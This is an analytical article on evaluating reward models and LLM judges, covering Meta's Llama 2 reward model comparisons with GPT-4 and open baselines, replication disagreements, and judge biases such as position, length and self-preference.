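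Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a helpful answer to a dangerous request is unsafe. They trained the Helpfulness model on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, drawn from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. They trained the Safety model on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with 10% helpfulness data mixed in.

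### The scores

One open baseline was Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-XL*, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes from SHP and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The other was OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), which has roughly 400 million parameters. Its training data included OpenAI's summary comparisons and HH-RLHF, but not SHP.

Touvron and colleagues gave GPT-4 the two answers and the instruction "Choose the best answer between A and B", with no examples. The instruction does not mention helpfulness or safety, so GPT-4 had to infer the criteria Meta's labellers used. The paper does not state the order of the answers, or whether GPT-4 was given each pair in both orders. If the order was random, any position bias pulled GPT-4's accuracy towards 50%. If the labellers' preferred answer usually came first, a bias towards first answers would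 have raised GPT-4's accuracy.

The table below gives the accuracies in percent. A dagger (†) marks a test set whose source was in the scorer's training data. A double dagger (‡) marks one whose source was only in the 10% of the Safety model's training data that covered helpfulness.

| Scorer | Meta Helpfulness | Meta Safety | Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Harmless | OpenAI summaries | SHP | Average |
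|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8† | 34.2 | 54.7 | 75.7† | 55.3 |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7† | 68.4† | 71.7† | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | 58.1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Meta's Safety model | 56.2‡ | 64.5† | 55.4‡ | 74.7† | 71.7‡ | 65.2‡ | 64.3 |
| Meta's Helpfulness model | 63.2† | 62.8† | 72.0† | 71.0† | 75.5† | 80.0† | 70.6 |

(The published averages are not the plain means of the six scores. For Open Assistant, the plain mean is 61.7.)

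Much of the pattern is explained by whether a model had trained on data from the same source as the test set, which the daggers mark. Open Assistant scored 68% to 72% on the three test sets from its own training sources and 53% to 55% on the other three. SteamSHP scored 67% and 76% on its own sources and at most 55% on the others. Neither of Meta's test sets came from a source the open models had trained on, while Meta's reward models had trained on more than a million comparisons from the same project.

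GPT-4 beat two small open models on two test sets that were out-of-distribution for both, and it lost to Meta's models where those were in-distribution. GPT-4 was not scored on the four public test sets, including those where the open models did well. The comparison also included no large open reward model.

SteamSHP was also handicapped by its input limit, which Stanford NLP gives as 512 tokens. Meta's examples averaged about 800 tokens for the conversation and a single answer, and about 1,000 in the last batch. Running SteamSHP on examples this long requires cutting much of the conversation, and Touvron and colleagues do not describe how they did this. The public examples were much shorter, averaging between 150 and 370 tokens on the four sets in the table.

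### How certain GPT-4's lead is

GPT-4 scored 58.6% on Meta Helpfulness, 4.8 points above Open Assistant. If the 14,000 test pairs are split evenly between Meta's two sets, each has about 7,000, and the standard error of GPT-4's score is 0.6 points. The standard error of the difference is 0.8 points even if the two results are treated as independent, so the lead is nearly six standard errors.

An uneven split would probably not change the conclusion. The lead on Meta Helpfulness is significant at the 5% level if the set has more than about 820 pairs. On Meta Safety, where GPT-4 led by 4.7 points, the threshold is about 860 pairs.

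Meta's conversations averaged 3.9 turns. If several test pairs come from the same conversation, the true standard errors are larger, but even if they were doubled, the lead would still be almost three standard errors on test sets of 7,000 pairs.

The prompt adds uncertainty that is harder to measure. Touvron and colleagues report only one wording, and a different wording or order of answers could have changed GPT-4's score by an unknown amount. The gap between GPT-4 and Meta's Helpfulness model on Meta Helpfulness was 4.6 points, about the same as GPT-4's lead over Open Assistant.

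### Why SteamSHP scored below chance on safety

SteamSHP's 34.2% on Anthropic Harmless is far below chance. As with Beaver-7B's low score on the cleaned helpfulness comparisons, the model's scores reflected a real difference between the answers but were usually higher for the answer labeled worse.

SteamSHP's training data explains the direction of this result. The Reddit votes in SHP come from forums such as askculinary and legaladvice, where people ask questions and vote for useful replies. Anthropic's helpfulness labels also favor answers that do what the user asked. In the harmlessness data, the reply that does what the user asked is often harmful and therefore labeled as rejected. According to the model card, SteamSHP predicts which answer people will find more helpful, and developers should not use it to judge harm.

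Lambert and colleagues later tested the two cases separately, and SteamSHP favoured compliance in both. On 100 dangerous requests, where the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply, it preferred the refusal only 3% of the time. On 250 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, it correctly preferred the real answer 88% of the time.

SteamSHP's score on Meta Safety was less extreme, at 43.8%. In most of those pairs, the two answers do not differ in safety. Touvron and colleagues report that only the chosen answer was safe in 18% of their safety comparisons, both answers were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. They removed comparisons in which only the rejected answer was safe. If SteamSHP got 3% right in the first group, as it did on the dangerous requests, and guessed at random in the other two, it would score 41.5%, close to its actual result.

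Training for safety had the opposite effect, though a milder one. Meta's Safety model scored only 55.4% on Anthropic Helpful and 56.2% on Meta Helpfulness, even though its training mix included helpfulness data.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

Because the labellers rated how much better the chosen answer was, Touvron and colleagues could also break down their own models' accuracy by the strength of the preference:

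| Reward model | Test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Meta Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety | Meta Helpfulness | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Safety | Meta Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness | Meta Safety | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |

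On Meta Helpfulness, the Helpfulness model's accuracy falls by 26 points from the clearest pairs to the closest ones. Touvron and colleagues attribute such declines to subjective judgments and to the fine details that distinguish similar answers. They also report that labellers agreed less on close pairs, so the highest achievable accuracy is lower there.

The overall score depends heavily on how many pairs of each rating the test set contains. The Helpfulness model would score 74.1% on a set split evenly between "significantly better" and "better" pairs, but 57.8% on a set split evenly between the two weakest ratings.

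Meta's sets contain many close pairs. The published averages imply that "significantly better" pairs make up at most 33% of Meta Helpfulness and at most 24% of Meta Safety. A larger share on Meta Helpfulness would raise the Helpfulness model's average above 63.2%, even if all the other pairs were of the closest kind. Anthropic's researchers had dropped the comparisons with the weakest ratings. This difference may be one reason the Helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic Helpful but only 63.2% on Meta Helpfulness, and it makes the two scores a poor basis for judging which data the model had learned better.

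Accuracy also differs less between scorers on close pairs. On Meta Helpfulness, the Helpfulness model beat the Safety model by 16.1 points on the clearest pairs and by only 2.5 on the closest. A larger share of close pairs would have narrowed the overall gap between the two models. Touvron and colleagues published no such breakdown for GPT-4 or the open baselines, so it is unclear whether GPT-4's lead came mainly from clear pairs.

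They also used the ratings in training. For the Helpfulness model, they subtracted a margin m from the score difference in the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

In the stronger of the two versions tested, the margin m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the chosen answer scores 0.8 higher than the rejected one, the standard loss is 0.37. With a margin of 3, the loss is 2.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

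This version raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on the closest pairs fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9%, but with only about 7,000 pairs in the set, that gain could be due to chance.

In Meta's safety results, accuracy depends on the kind of pair as well as the strength of the preference. The Safety model was right on 94.3% of pairs in which only the chosen answer was safe, but on only 56.9% of pairs with two safe answers and 59.9% of pairs with two unsafe ones. Weighting these figures by each kind's share of the full data (18%, 47% and 35%) gives 64.7%, close to the published 64.5%, so the test set probably has about the same mix.

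With that mix, a scorer that always picked the safe answer when only one was safe, and guessed on all other pairs, would get 59%. GPT-4 got 58.1%, which could reflect excellent recognition of unsafe answers or moderate skill on all three kinds of pair.

Overall accuracy can miss a large improvement in how well a reward model catches unsafe answers. When training the Safety model, Touvron and colleagues added a second loss that taught it to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Accuracy on Meta Safety rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers that the model caught at a fixed score threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

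### Two papers disagree about SteamSHP

In October 2023, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also reported accuracies for the same two open baselines, Open Assistant and SteamSHP, to compare them with its own reward model, UltraRM. Its figures for Open Assistant nearly match Meta's, but its figures for SteamSHP are much lower. Lambert and colleagues tested both models again in 2024 for RewardBench.

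| Scorer | Test set | Meta, July 2023 | UltraFeedback, October 2023 | RewardBench, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | Anthropic Helpful | 66.8 | 55.4 | 63.3 |
| SteamSHP-XL | OpenAI summaries | 54.7 | 48.4 | 53.2 |
| SteamSHP-XL | SHP | 75.7 | 51.6 | 79.6 |
| Open Assistant | Anthropic Helpful | 67.7 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Open Assistant | OpenAI summaries | 71.7 | 71.8 | 76.7 |
| Open Assistant | SHP | 55.0 | 53.9 | 33.8 |

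Part of the disagreement comes from SteamSHP's unusual design. It is a trained preference model, but its normal input resembles a judge's prompt, with a post, responses A and B, and the question of which is better. It outputs A or B. This format makes it vulnerable to position bias.

Cui and colleagues noticed the bias, ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two accuracies:

| Order of the answers | Anthropic Helpful | WebGPT | OpenAI summaries | SHP |
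|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer first | 72.0 | 72.4 | 52.8 | 71.8 |
| Rejected answer first | 38.8 | 52.9 | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| Average | 55.4 | 62.6 | 48.4 | 51.6 |

WebGPT is an OpenAI dataset of comparisons between answers to questions, where the answers were written with the help of web searches. On SHP, SteamSHP picked the first answer 71.8% of the time when that answer was better and 68.6% of the time when it was worse, so the quality of the answers hardly affected its choice.

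Meta probably avoided this problem by scoring each answer separately. The model card also describes a way to do this. The user enters the answer as response A and a single full stop as response B, then takes the probability that the model assigns to A as the answer's score. Comparing the scores of two answers gives a ranking that doesn't depend on their order. Touvron and colleagues note that all the reward models in their comparison can score an answer without being given the other one, which suggests that they used this method.

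But position bias cannot fully explain why SteamSHP could barely recognise the better answer in the tests by Cui and colleagues. Stanford NLP reports 72.8% accuracy for the normal two-answer input on test data from SHP and Anthropic, and 73.1% on the Anthropic part alone. Scoring the answers separately, which removes any effect of their order, lowered the overall figure by only 0.6 points. SteamSHP must therefore have recognised the better answer in most of these pairs.

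Something else in their setup must have differed, but the published details are not enough to tell what. According to the model card, users should remove line breaks from the post and the answers, and shorten only the post when the input exceeds 512 tokens. Software that instead cuts off the end of a long input would remove the question and part of response B. That could create a preference for response A, but it would not explain the strong bias on Anthropic Helpful, where most inputs are short enough to fit.

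The WebGPT result also suggests a fault in the inputs. SteamSHP scored 62.6% on WebGPT, the best of any open baseline that Cui and colleagues tested on that set, even though it had not trained on WebGPT. It scored only 55.4% and 51.6% on the two sources it had trained on, where a working model should do best.

Implementation faults are common in reward models. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes one that comes from a widely used software library. The library's standard classifier gives a score for each class, and many released reward models have several scores even though they need only one.

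The RewardBench results support Meta's higher figures for SteamSHP. SteamSHP's 79.6% on SHP is not strictly comparable with those figures, because Lambert and colleagues kept only pairs with a wide gap in votes, which should be easier. This selection may also have contributed to Open Assistant's drop to 33.8%, though it is unclear why a wider gap would push accuracy so far below chance.

GPT-4's lead over SteamSHP would mean little if Meta had run SteamSHP incorrectly. A general fault is unlikely, because SteamSHP scored well in Meta's test on the sources it was trained on, but the shortening of Meta's long conversations may still have lowered its accuracy somewhat. Meta's figures for Open Assistant are a more reliable basis for comparison with GPT-4, because they agree with Open Assistant's own results of 71.5% on summaries and 69.3% on Anthropic's data.

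### UltraRM, a stronger open baseline

UltraRM, an open reward model, was released within three months of the Llama 2 paper. To build its training data, Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts, collected four answers to each from a pool of 17 language models, and had GPT-4 rate every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. These ratings gave 340,025 preference pairs without human labels. The researchers added 409,677 pairs from SHP, Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summarization data, and trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all of them.

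Cui and colleagues also trained a version on the GPT-4 ratings alone. The row for Meta repeats the figures from the Llama 2 paper because they had no access to Meta's reward model.

| Reward model | Anthropic Helpful | WebGPT | OpenAI summaries | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 67.6† | – | 71.8† | 53.9 |
| UltraRM, GPT-4 ratings only | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| UltraRM, all data | 71.0† | 65.2 | 74.0† | 73.7† |
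| Meta's Helpfulness model | 72.0† | – | 75.5† | 80.0† |

The full version came within 1.5 points of Meta's model on two of the three sets they share, though Cui and colleagues list Meta's model at 70 billion parameters. All three sets were in-distribution for both models.

The version trained on GPT-4 ratings alone is more informative about transfer. It scored between 65% and 68% on four sets of human preferences, none of which supplied its training pairs. Open Assistant and SteamSHP had managed no more than 55% outside their own sources in Meta's test. An open reward model could therefore do much better on unfamiliar data than Meta's two baselines did. (Cui and colleagues removed overlaps with three chat benchmarks from their data but did not check thoroughly for overlaps with other test sets, so some contamination is possible.)

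Nobody outside Meta could run UltraRM on Meta's private test sets, so whether it would have matched GPT-4's 58.6% there is unknown.

### Later GPT-4 versions on the public test sets

The RewardBench results allow a comparison with GPT-4 on the public sets, for which Meta reported no GPT-4 results. But they use 2024 versions of GPT-4, which are newer than the one Meta used, and they cover RewardBench's selection of test pairs.

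| Scorer | Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Harmless | OpenAI summaries | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 63.3† | 38.4 | 53.2 | 79.6† |
| Open Assistant | 70.9† | 56.4† | 76.7† | 33.8 |
| UltraRM | 66.9† | 44.2 | 69.4† | 75.8† |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 68.3 | 52.4 | 68.1 | 66.8 |

Open Assistant beat GPT-4 Turbo on all three sets from its training sources, by 8.6 points on the summaries. SteamSHP beat GPT-4 Turbo by 12.8 points on SHP. An earlier GPT-4 version from January 2024 scored 8 points lower on Anthropic Helpful and about the same on the other sets. If Touvron and colleagues had tested GPT-4 on the public sets in 2023, GPT-4 would probably have scored below at least one of the open baselines on several of them.

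GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy varied much less across sources. Its lowest score was 52.4%, while SteamSHP and Open Assistant each scored below 40% on a set from outside their training sources. UltraRM and SteamSHP both scored below chance on Anthropic Harmless. UltraRM's training mix had no deliberately included safety data.

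## 2023–2024: why GPT-4 could beat models trained on preferences

GPT-4's lead over the two open baselines in Meta's test has four possible explanations. GPT-4 was a far more capable language model than the small ones the baselines were built on. The test pairs were unlike the baselines' training data. GPT-4, or models that write like it, may have supplied some of the labels or preferred answers. The baselines may also have been weak reward models, or Meta may have run them badly.

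Later experiments mostly support the view that GPT-4 won both because it was more capable and because the test data was unfamiliar to the models trained on preferences. Using GPT-4's own labels and answers distorts some other comparisons, but it cannot explain the result in Meta's test. If the reward models were run badly, that could explain part of GPT-4's lead over SteamSHP, but probably not its lead over Open Assistant.

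### Training and capability

GPT-4 and Open Assistant differ in both capability and training, so comparing them cannot separate the two. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, held capability fixed by building every scorer on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained some versions on pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset of GPT-4 ratings behind UltraRM. They then tested all versions on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, whose pairs cover chat, reasoning and safety. The accuracies are in percent:

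| Version of the 8B model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict at once | 52.3 | 60.6 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 67.8 | 75.2 |
| Trained as a standard reward model | 73–74 | below 78.9 |
| Trained, verdict at once | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| Trained, reasoning first | 73.9 | 81.9 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 77.8% for the untrained judge that reasons first on RewardBench.)

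Without training or reasoning, the model did little better than guessing on UltraFeedback. Letting it reason before judging added 15.5 points, and training added about 6 more. Training therefore helps a model on pairs like those it learned from. But the labels came from GPT-4's ratings, so part of the gain may come from predicting GPT-4's preferences better, rather than people's.

Mahan and colleagues trained the version in the last row on its own explanations. They sampled explanations from the model, checked whether each ended in the labelled answer, and used direct preference optimization to make the successful explanations more probable than the failed ones.

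Meta's prompt asked GPT-4 only to choose between A and B. If GPT-4 answered immediately, it might have scored higher than 58.6% by reasoning first. Reasoning would probably have raised its score less than the 8B model's, which started close to chance.

This experiment holds capability fixed, so it can't show how much a stronger model gains. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* provides evidence on that. It tested three general-purpose judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors question two anonymous models and vote on the answers. GPT-4 matched the visitor's vote 64% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Claude-v1. These figures include ties and count a judge's inconsistent verdicts as ties, so random guessing would give 33%.

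The gap was much smaller when both the judge and the visitor picked a winner. GPT-4 agreed with the visitor in 87% of these cases, GPT-3.5 in 83% and Claude-v1 in 84%. GPT-4's advantage came mainly from reaching a clear decision more often, with 1,944 such cases against 1,567 for GPT-3.5 and 1,475 for Claude-v1.

Using a stronger judge added ten points, while training added six to the 8B model once it reasoned first. The two gains aren't directly comparable because they come from different data and different ways of counting ties, but they make it plausible that a much stronger model can win without training.

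GPT-4 does not always beat trained reward models. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, used data written by GPT-4 Turbo to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model on preferences that depend on a stated context, such as a user's goals. The reward model beat both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on test pairs that came with such a context.

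### Unfamiliar test pairs

Mahan and colleagues also trained their 8B scorers on UltraInteract, a dataset about mathematics, code and logic. On RewardBench, most of these scorers did worse than the same model without any training:

| Version of the 8B model | UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning first | 68.8 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Trained as a standard reward model | about 94 | below 50 | below 78 |
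| Trained, verdict at once | about 94 | 70.8 | below 78 |
| Trained, reasoning first | 90.2 | 87.2 | 75.0 |

The standard reward model gained about 25 points on data like its training data but fell below chance on other reasoning problems. All four rows use the same underlying model, so a difference in capability cannot explain this. An untrained judge can therefore beat a trained reward model of equal size if the test pairs differ enough from the training pairs.

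How much accuracy carries over to other datasets depends on the training data and the training method. UltraFeedback covers general instructions, and the scorers trained on it did about as well as the untrained judge on RewardBench, or better. The version that learned to reason before judging kept most of its accuracy on other datasets.

In Meta's test, GPT-4 had both advantages. It was more capable than the baselines, and neither baseline had trained on comparisons from Meta's project.

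### Labels and answers from GPT-4

Meta's labellers were people, and both answers in each pair came from variants of Meta's own chat model, so GPT-4 could not have scored higher by favouring its own answers or matching its own labels. It may have favoured some of the same traits as the labellers, such as length or thoroughness, but on this test such agreement counts as accuracy.

The explanation is much stronger for datasets that GPT-4 helped to build. A GPT-4 judge has an advantage on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, and on the version of HH-RLHF that Liu and colleagues cleaned using GPT-4's judgments. A reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings shares some of that advantage.

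Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes an indirect link, "preference leakage", in which a judge favours answers from a model that learned from the judge's output. This can also happen when the training data came from a different model, if that model and the judge belong to the same family or one descends from the other. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers and the judge's later training data affect how strongly a judge favours its own output.

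### Weak or badly run baselines

Both baselines were weak in that they were small, so this is largely the capability explanation again. UltraRM, an open reward model, soon did much better on unfamiliar data.

A reward model can also score poorly because it was run badly. This is unlikely for Open Assistant, whose scores in Meta's test matched its developers' own, but shortening long conversations may account for some of GPT-4's lead over SteamSHP. Later work with the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations showed that a judge's accuracy depends on its prompt, so a bad prompt can lower a judge's score too.

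### How often GPT-4 agreed with people in 2023

The best-known evidence for using GPT-4 as a judge comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six language models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The table gives the rate of agreement, with the number of votes in brackets:

| Who is compared | All votes, including ties | Both picked a winner |
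|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, first question | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| Two people, first question | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| GPT-4 and a person, follow-up | 66% (1,325) | 85% (864) |
| Two people, follow-up | 67% (707) | 82% (474) |

GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts count as ties in the first column and are excluded from the second. Agreement by chance would be 33% in the first and 50% in the second.

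The often-repeated claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time is based on the second column, which leaves out over a third of the comparisons. On the first question, the two columns together imply that GPT-4 and a person picked the same winner in about 54% of comparisons and opposite winners in 10%. Both declared a tie in 12%, and only one did in the remaining 24%. The corresponding shares for two people are similar, at 54%, 13%, 9% and 24%.

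GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is not clearly higher than the 81% agreement between two people. The difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points if every vote is independent, and probably more because many votes concern the same questions. Even a clearly higher figure would not mean that GPT-4 is a better judge than a person. If two people agree 81% of the time, a scorer that always sides with the majority will match a random person on 81% to 89% of comparisons.

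GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench and its 58.6% accuracy on Meta Helpfulness come from tests of very different difficulty. MT-Bench compares strong models with weak ones, including LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Meta compared variants of a single chat model, and its labellers had to pick a winner even when the answers were almost equally good.

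Raw agreement also includes matches that would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa removes them:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With two options and a chance rate of 50%, agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70, and 58.6% gives only 0.17. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 points below raw agreement. Judges' ranks shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks.

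Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, offered no ties. Crowdworkers could mark an answer as only slightly better, but the researchers counted that as an ordinary preference. The released data include 650 pairs that four people each labelled. The researchers took the majority vote of three people and measured how often other labellers matched it:

| Labeller | Agreement with the majority of three people |
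|---|---|
| A fourth person | 66% |
| A pool of 13 prompted models | 65% |
| The best single GPT-4 prompt | 68% |

Only five of the 13 prompts in the pool used GPT-4. The others used ChatGPT or an older OpenAI model. If the three figures were computed from those 650 pairs, each has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so they are hard to tell apart.

Labelers with similar agreement rates can disagree in different ways. One person's label differed from the majority of three other people 35% of the time, while one GPT-4 prompt differed from the majority of its own repeated verdicts only 10% of the time. When Dubois and colleagues compared the majority vote of people with the majority vote of GPT-4, one of the best GPT-4 prompts still differed from people on 33% of pairs. GPT-4 was much more consistent than people, but most of its disagreement with them remained even when it was asked repeatedly.

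The choice of crowdworkers may have slightly raised the measured agreement. From 34 candidates, the researchers hired the 16 whose labels best matched the researchers' own. They later dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only around 50% of the time.

### When a model may replace a human labeller

An agreement rate alone is not enough to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether the model's labels are at least as good as those of a person from the group it would replace.

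The researcher needs at least three people to label a sample of 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and compares that person's label and the model's with the labels of the others. Suppose the others chose answer A. If the model also chose A and the left-out person chose B, the model did better on that item. If the model and the left-out person both chose A, they did equally well.

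A significance test then checks whether the model did well enough against that person, allowing for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues also report the average probability that the model's label is as good as or better than a person's, which can be used to compare judges.

They tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets, two of which combined text with images. On nine datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones, and examples in the prompt generally helped. Asking the model to reason first did not have a similar benefit, unlike in the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

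Trying many combinations makes it more likely that one will pass, so nine out of ten is not the success rate of a typical judge. A pass also applies only to the task and group of people tested. Bavaresco (2025) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels, and reports large differences between tasks. The models' reliability depended on the property they judged, the expertise of the human labellers, and whether a person or a model had written the text.

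### Position bias

Position bias can greatly raise or lower a judge's measured accuracy. A hypothetical judge might pick the chosen answer in both orders on 60% of pairs, the rejected answer in both orders on 15%, and whichever answer comes first on the other 25%.

| Order of the answers | Treatment of inconsistent verdicts | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always first | – | 85% |
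| Chosen answer always second | – | 60% |
| Random order, one run | – | 72.5% |
| Both orders | Count as errors | 60% |
| Both orders | Earn half a point | 72.5% |
| Both orders | Drop the pair | 80% |

Asking the judge to compare each pair twice, with the order swapped, keeps the position of the chosen answer from affecting the result. If inconsistent verdicts earn half a point, the expected accuracy is the same as for one run in random order, but the measured accuracy varies less.

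In the MT-Bench paper's test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Claude-v1. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the researchers cautioned that greater consistency may not mean greater accuracy.

Judges are especially prone to position bias when two answers are close in quality. Another paper called *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), examined 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations. It found that position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and only weakly on their length. Test sets with many near-ties, such as Meta's, are therefore more susceptible to it.

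Repeating a question with the answers in the same order does not reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found two judges in commercial use that almost always gave the same verdict when asked again (a reliability above 0.95) but still had severe position bias.

### Length and format bias

People often prefer long answers, so a model that favors them is not always making an error. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the pool of prompted models chose it 64% of the time. People preferred answers containing lists 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the models.

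On that data, a rule that always picks the longer answer would be 62% accurate. The same rule would score 50% on a test set where the chosen answer is longer half the time. A judge's bias toward longer answers therefore raises its accuracy when labellers share that bias and lowers it when they don't. Meta did not report a length-only baseline for its own test sets, so it is unclear how close this rule would come to GPT-4's 58.6% accuracy on them.

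Padding answers without adding information is a clearer test. The MT-Bench researchers took 23 answers containing lists and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

Measurements from 2026 seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found very little bias towards long answers, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, found that presentation often changed the verdict. The researchers looked for features that could explain why judges and people disagreed. Then, in cases where the two agreed, they rewrote an answer to change one feature and checked whether the judge reversed its choice.

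According to EconoTimes' news report *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, judges reversed their choice in an average of 28.6% of cases after a rewrite as a comprehensive list, 19.6% after one that focused more on implementation, and 15.4% after one in a more professional tone. Technical jargon and narrative structure had effects of about 8% each. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of the list rewrites and in 36.6% of separate tests that changed an answer's length.

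These figures are not error rates, because a rewrite can change an answer's quality and people might also have changed their minds. The two papers also measure different things. A judge can reverse many choices when an answer is rewritten and still show almost no average preference for longer answers, if the reversals go in both directions. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions, and others could produce a larger bias.

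One remedy is to adjust the judge's verdicts afterwards without changing the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used regression to estimate how much of a judge's preference came from length and to remove that part. *Auditing the Judge* applies regression to several features, and EconoTimes reports that it corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by bias. Such an adjustment can lower accuracy if the human labels contain the preference it removes.

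Trained reward models have such biases too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and the general-purpose model Claude 3.7 Sonnet were each highly susceptible to several.

### Self-preference bias

A judge that favours its own answers is more accurate when it wrote the chosen answers and less accurate when it wrote the rejected ones. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers considered the data too limited to establish a bias, and a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

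In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal-quality answers in both orders.

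The researchers measured how often a model picked its own answer in both orders, and how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the pair. The difference between the two rates is its self-preference:

| Judge | Picks its own answer in both orders | Picks another model's designated answer in both orders | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
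| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Of the 20 models, eight showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers and nine for those of others. On a test set containing only equal-quality pairs like these, LongCat would pick the chosen answer in both orders 74% of the time if it had written every chosen answer, but at most 26% of the time if it had written every rejected one.

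The study found no clear relationship between capability and self-preference, although news coverage presented it as evidence that smarter models may be more biased judges. Of the thirteen models that could recognise a much better answer at least 80% of the time, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three were close to neutral. A developer therefore has to test a judge for self-preference instead of inferring it from the model's general ability.

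Some individual results look doubtful. Kimi-K2-Thinking identified the much better answer only 51% of the time, which is surprisingly low for a reasoning model. The prompt asked for a single letter, which may not have suited such models. The measure also relies on GPT-5 and Gemini to classify which answers are equally good. Their classifications matched those of human experts 79.8% of the time on a sample of difficult cases.

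Swapping the order of the answers does not correct self-preference, since a judge can recognise its own style in either position. Yang and colleagues instead had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four models they treated. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three models' fell by less than 20% on average.

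## 2024: RewardBench and the first public ranking of reward models

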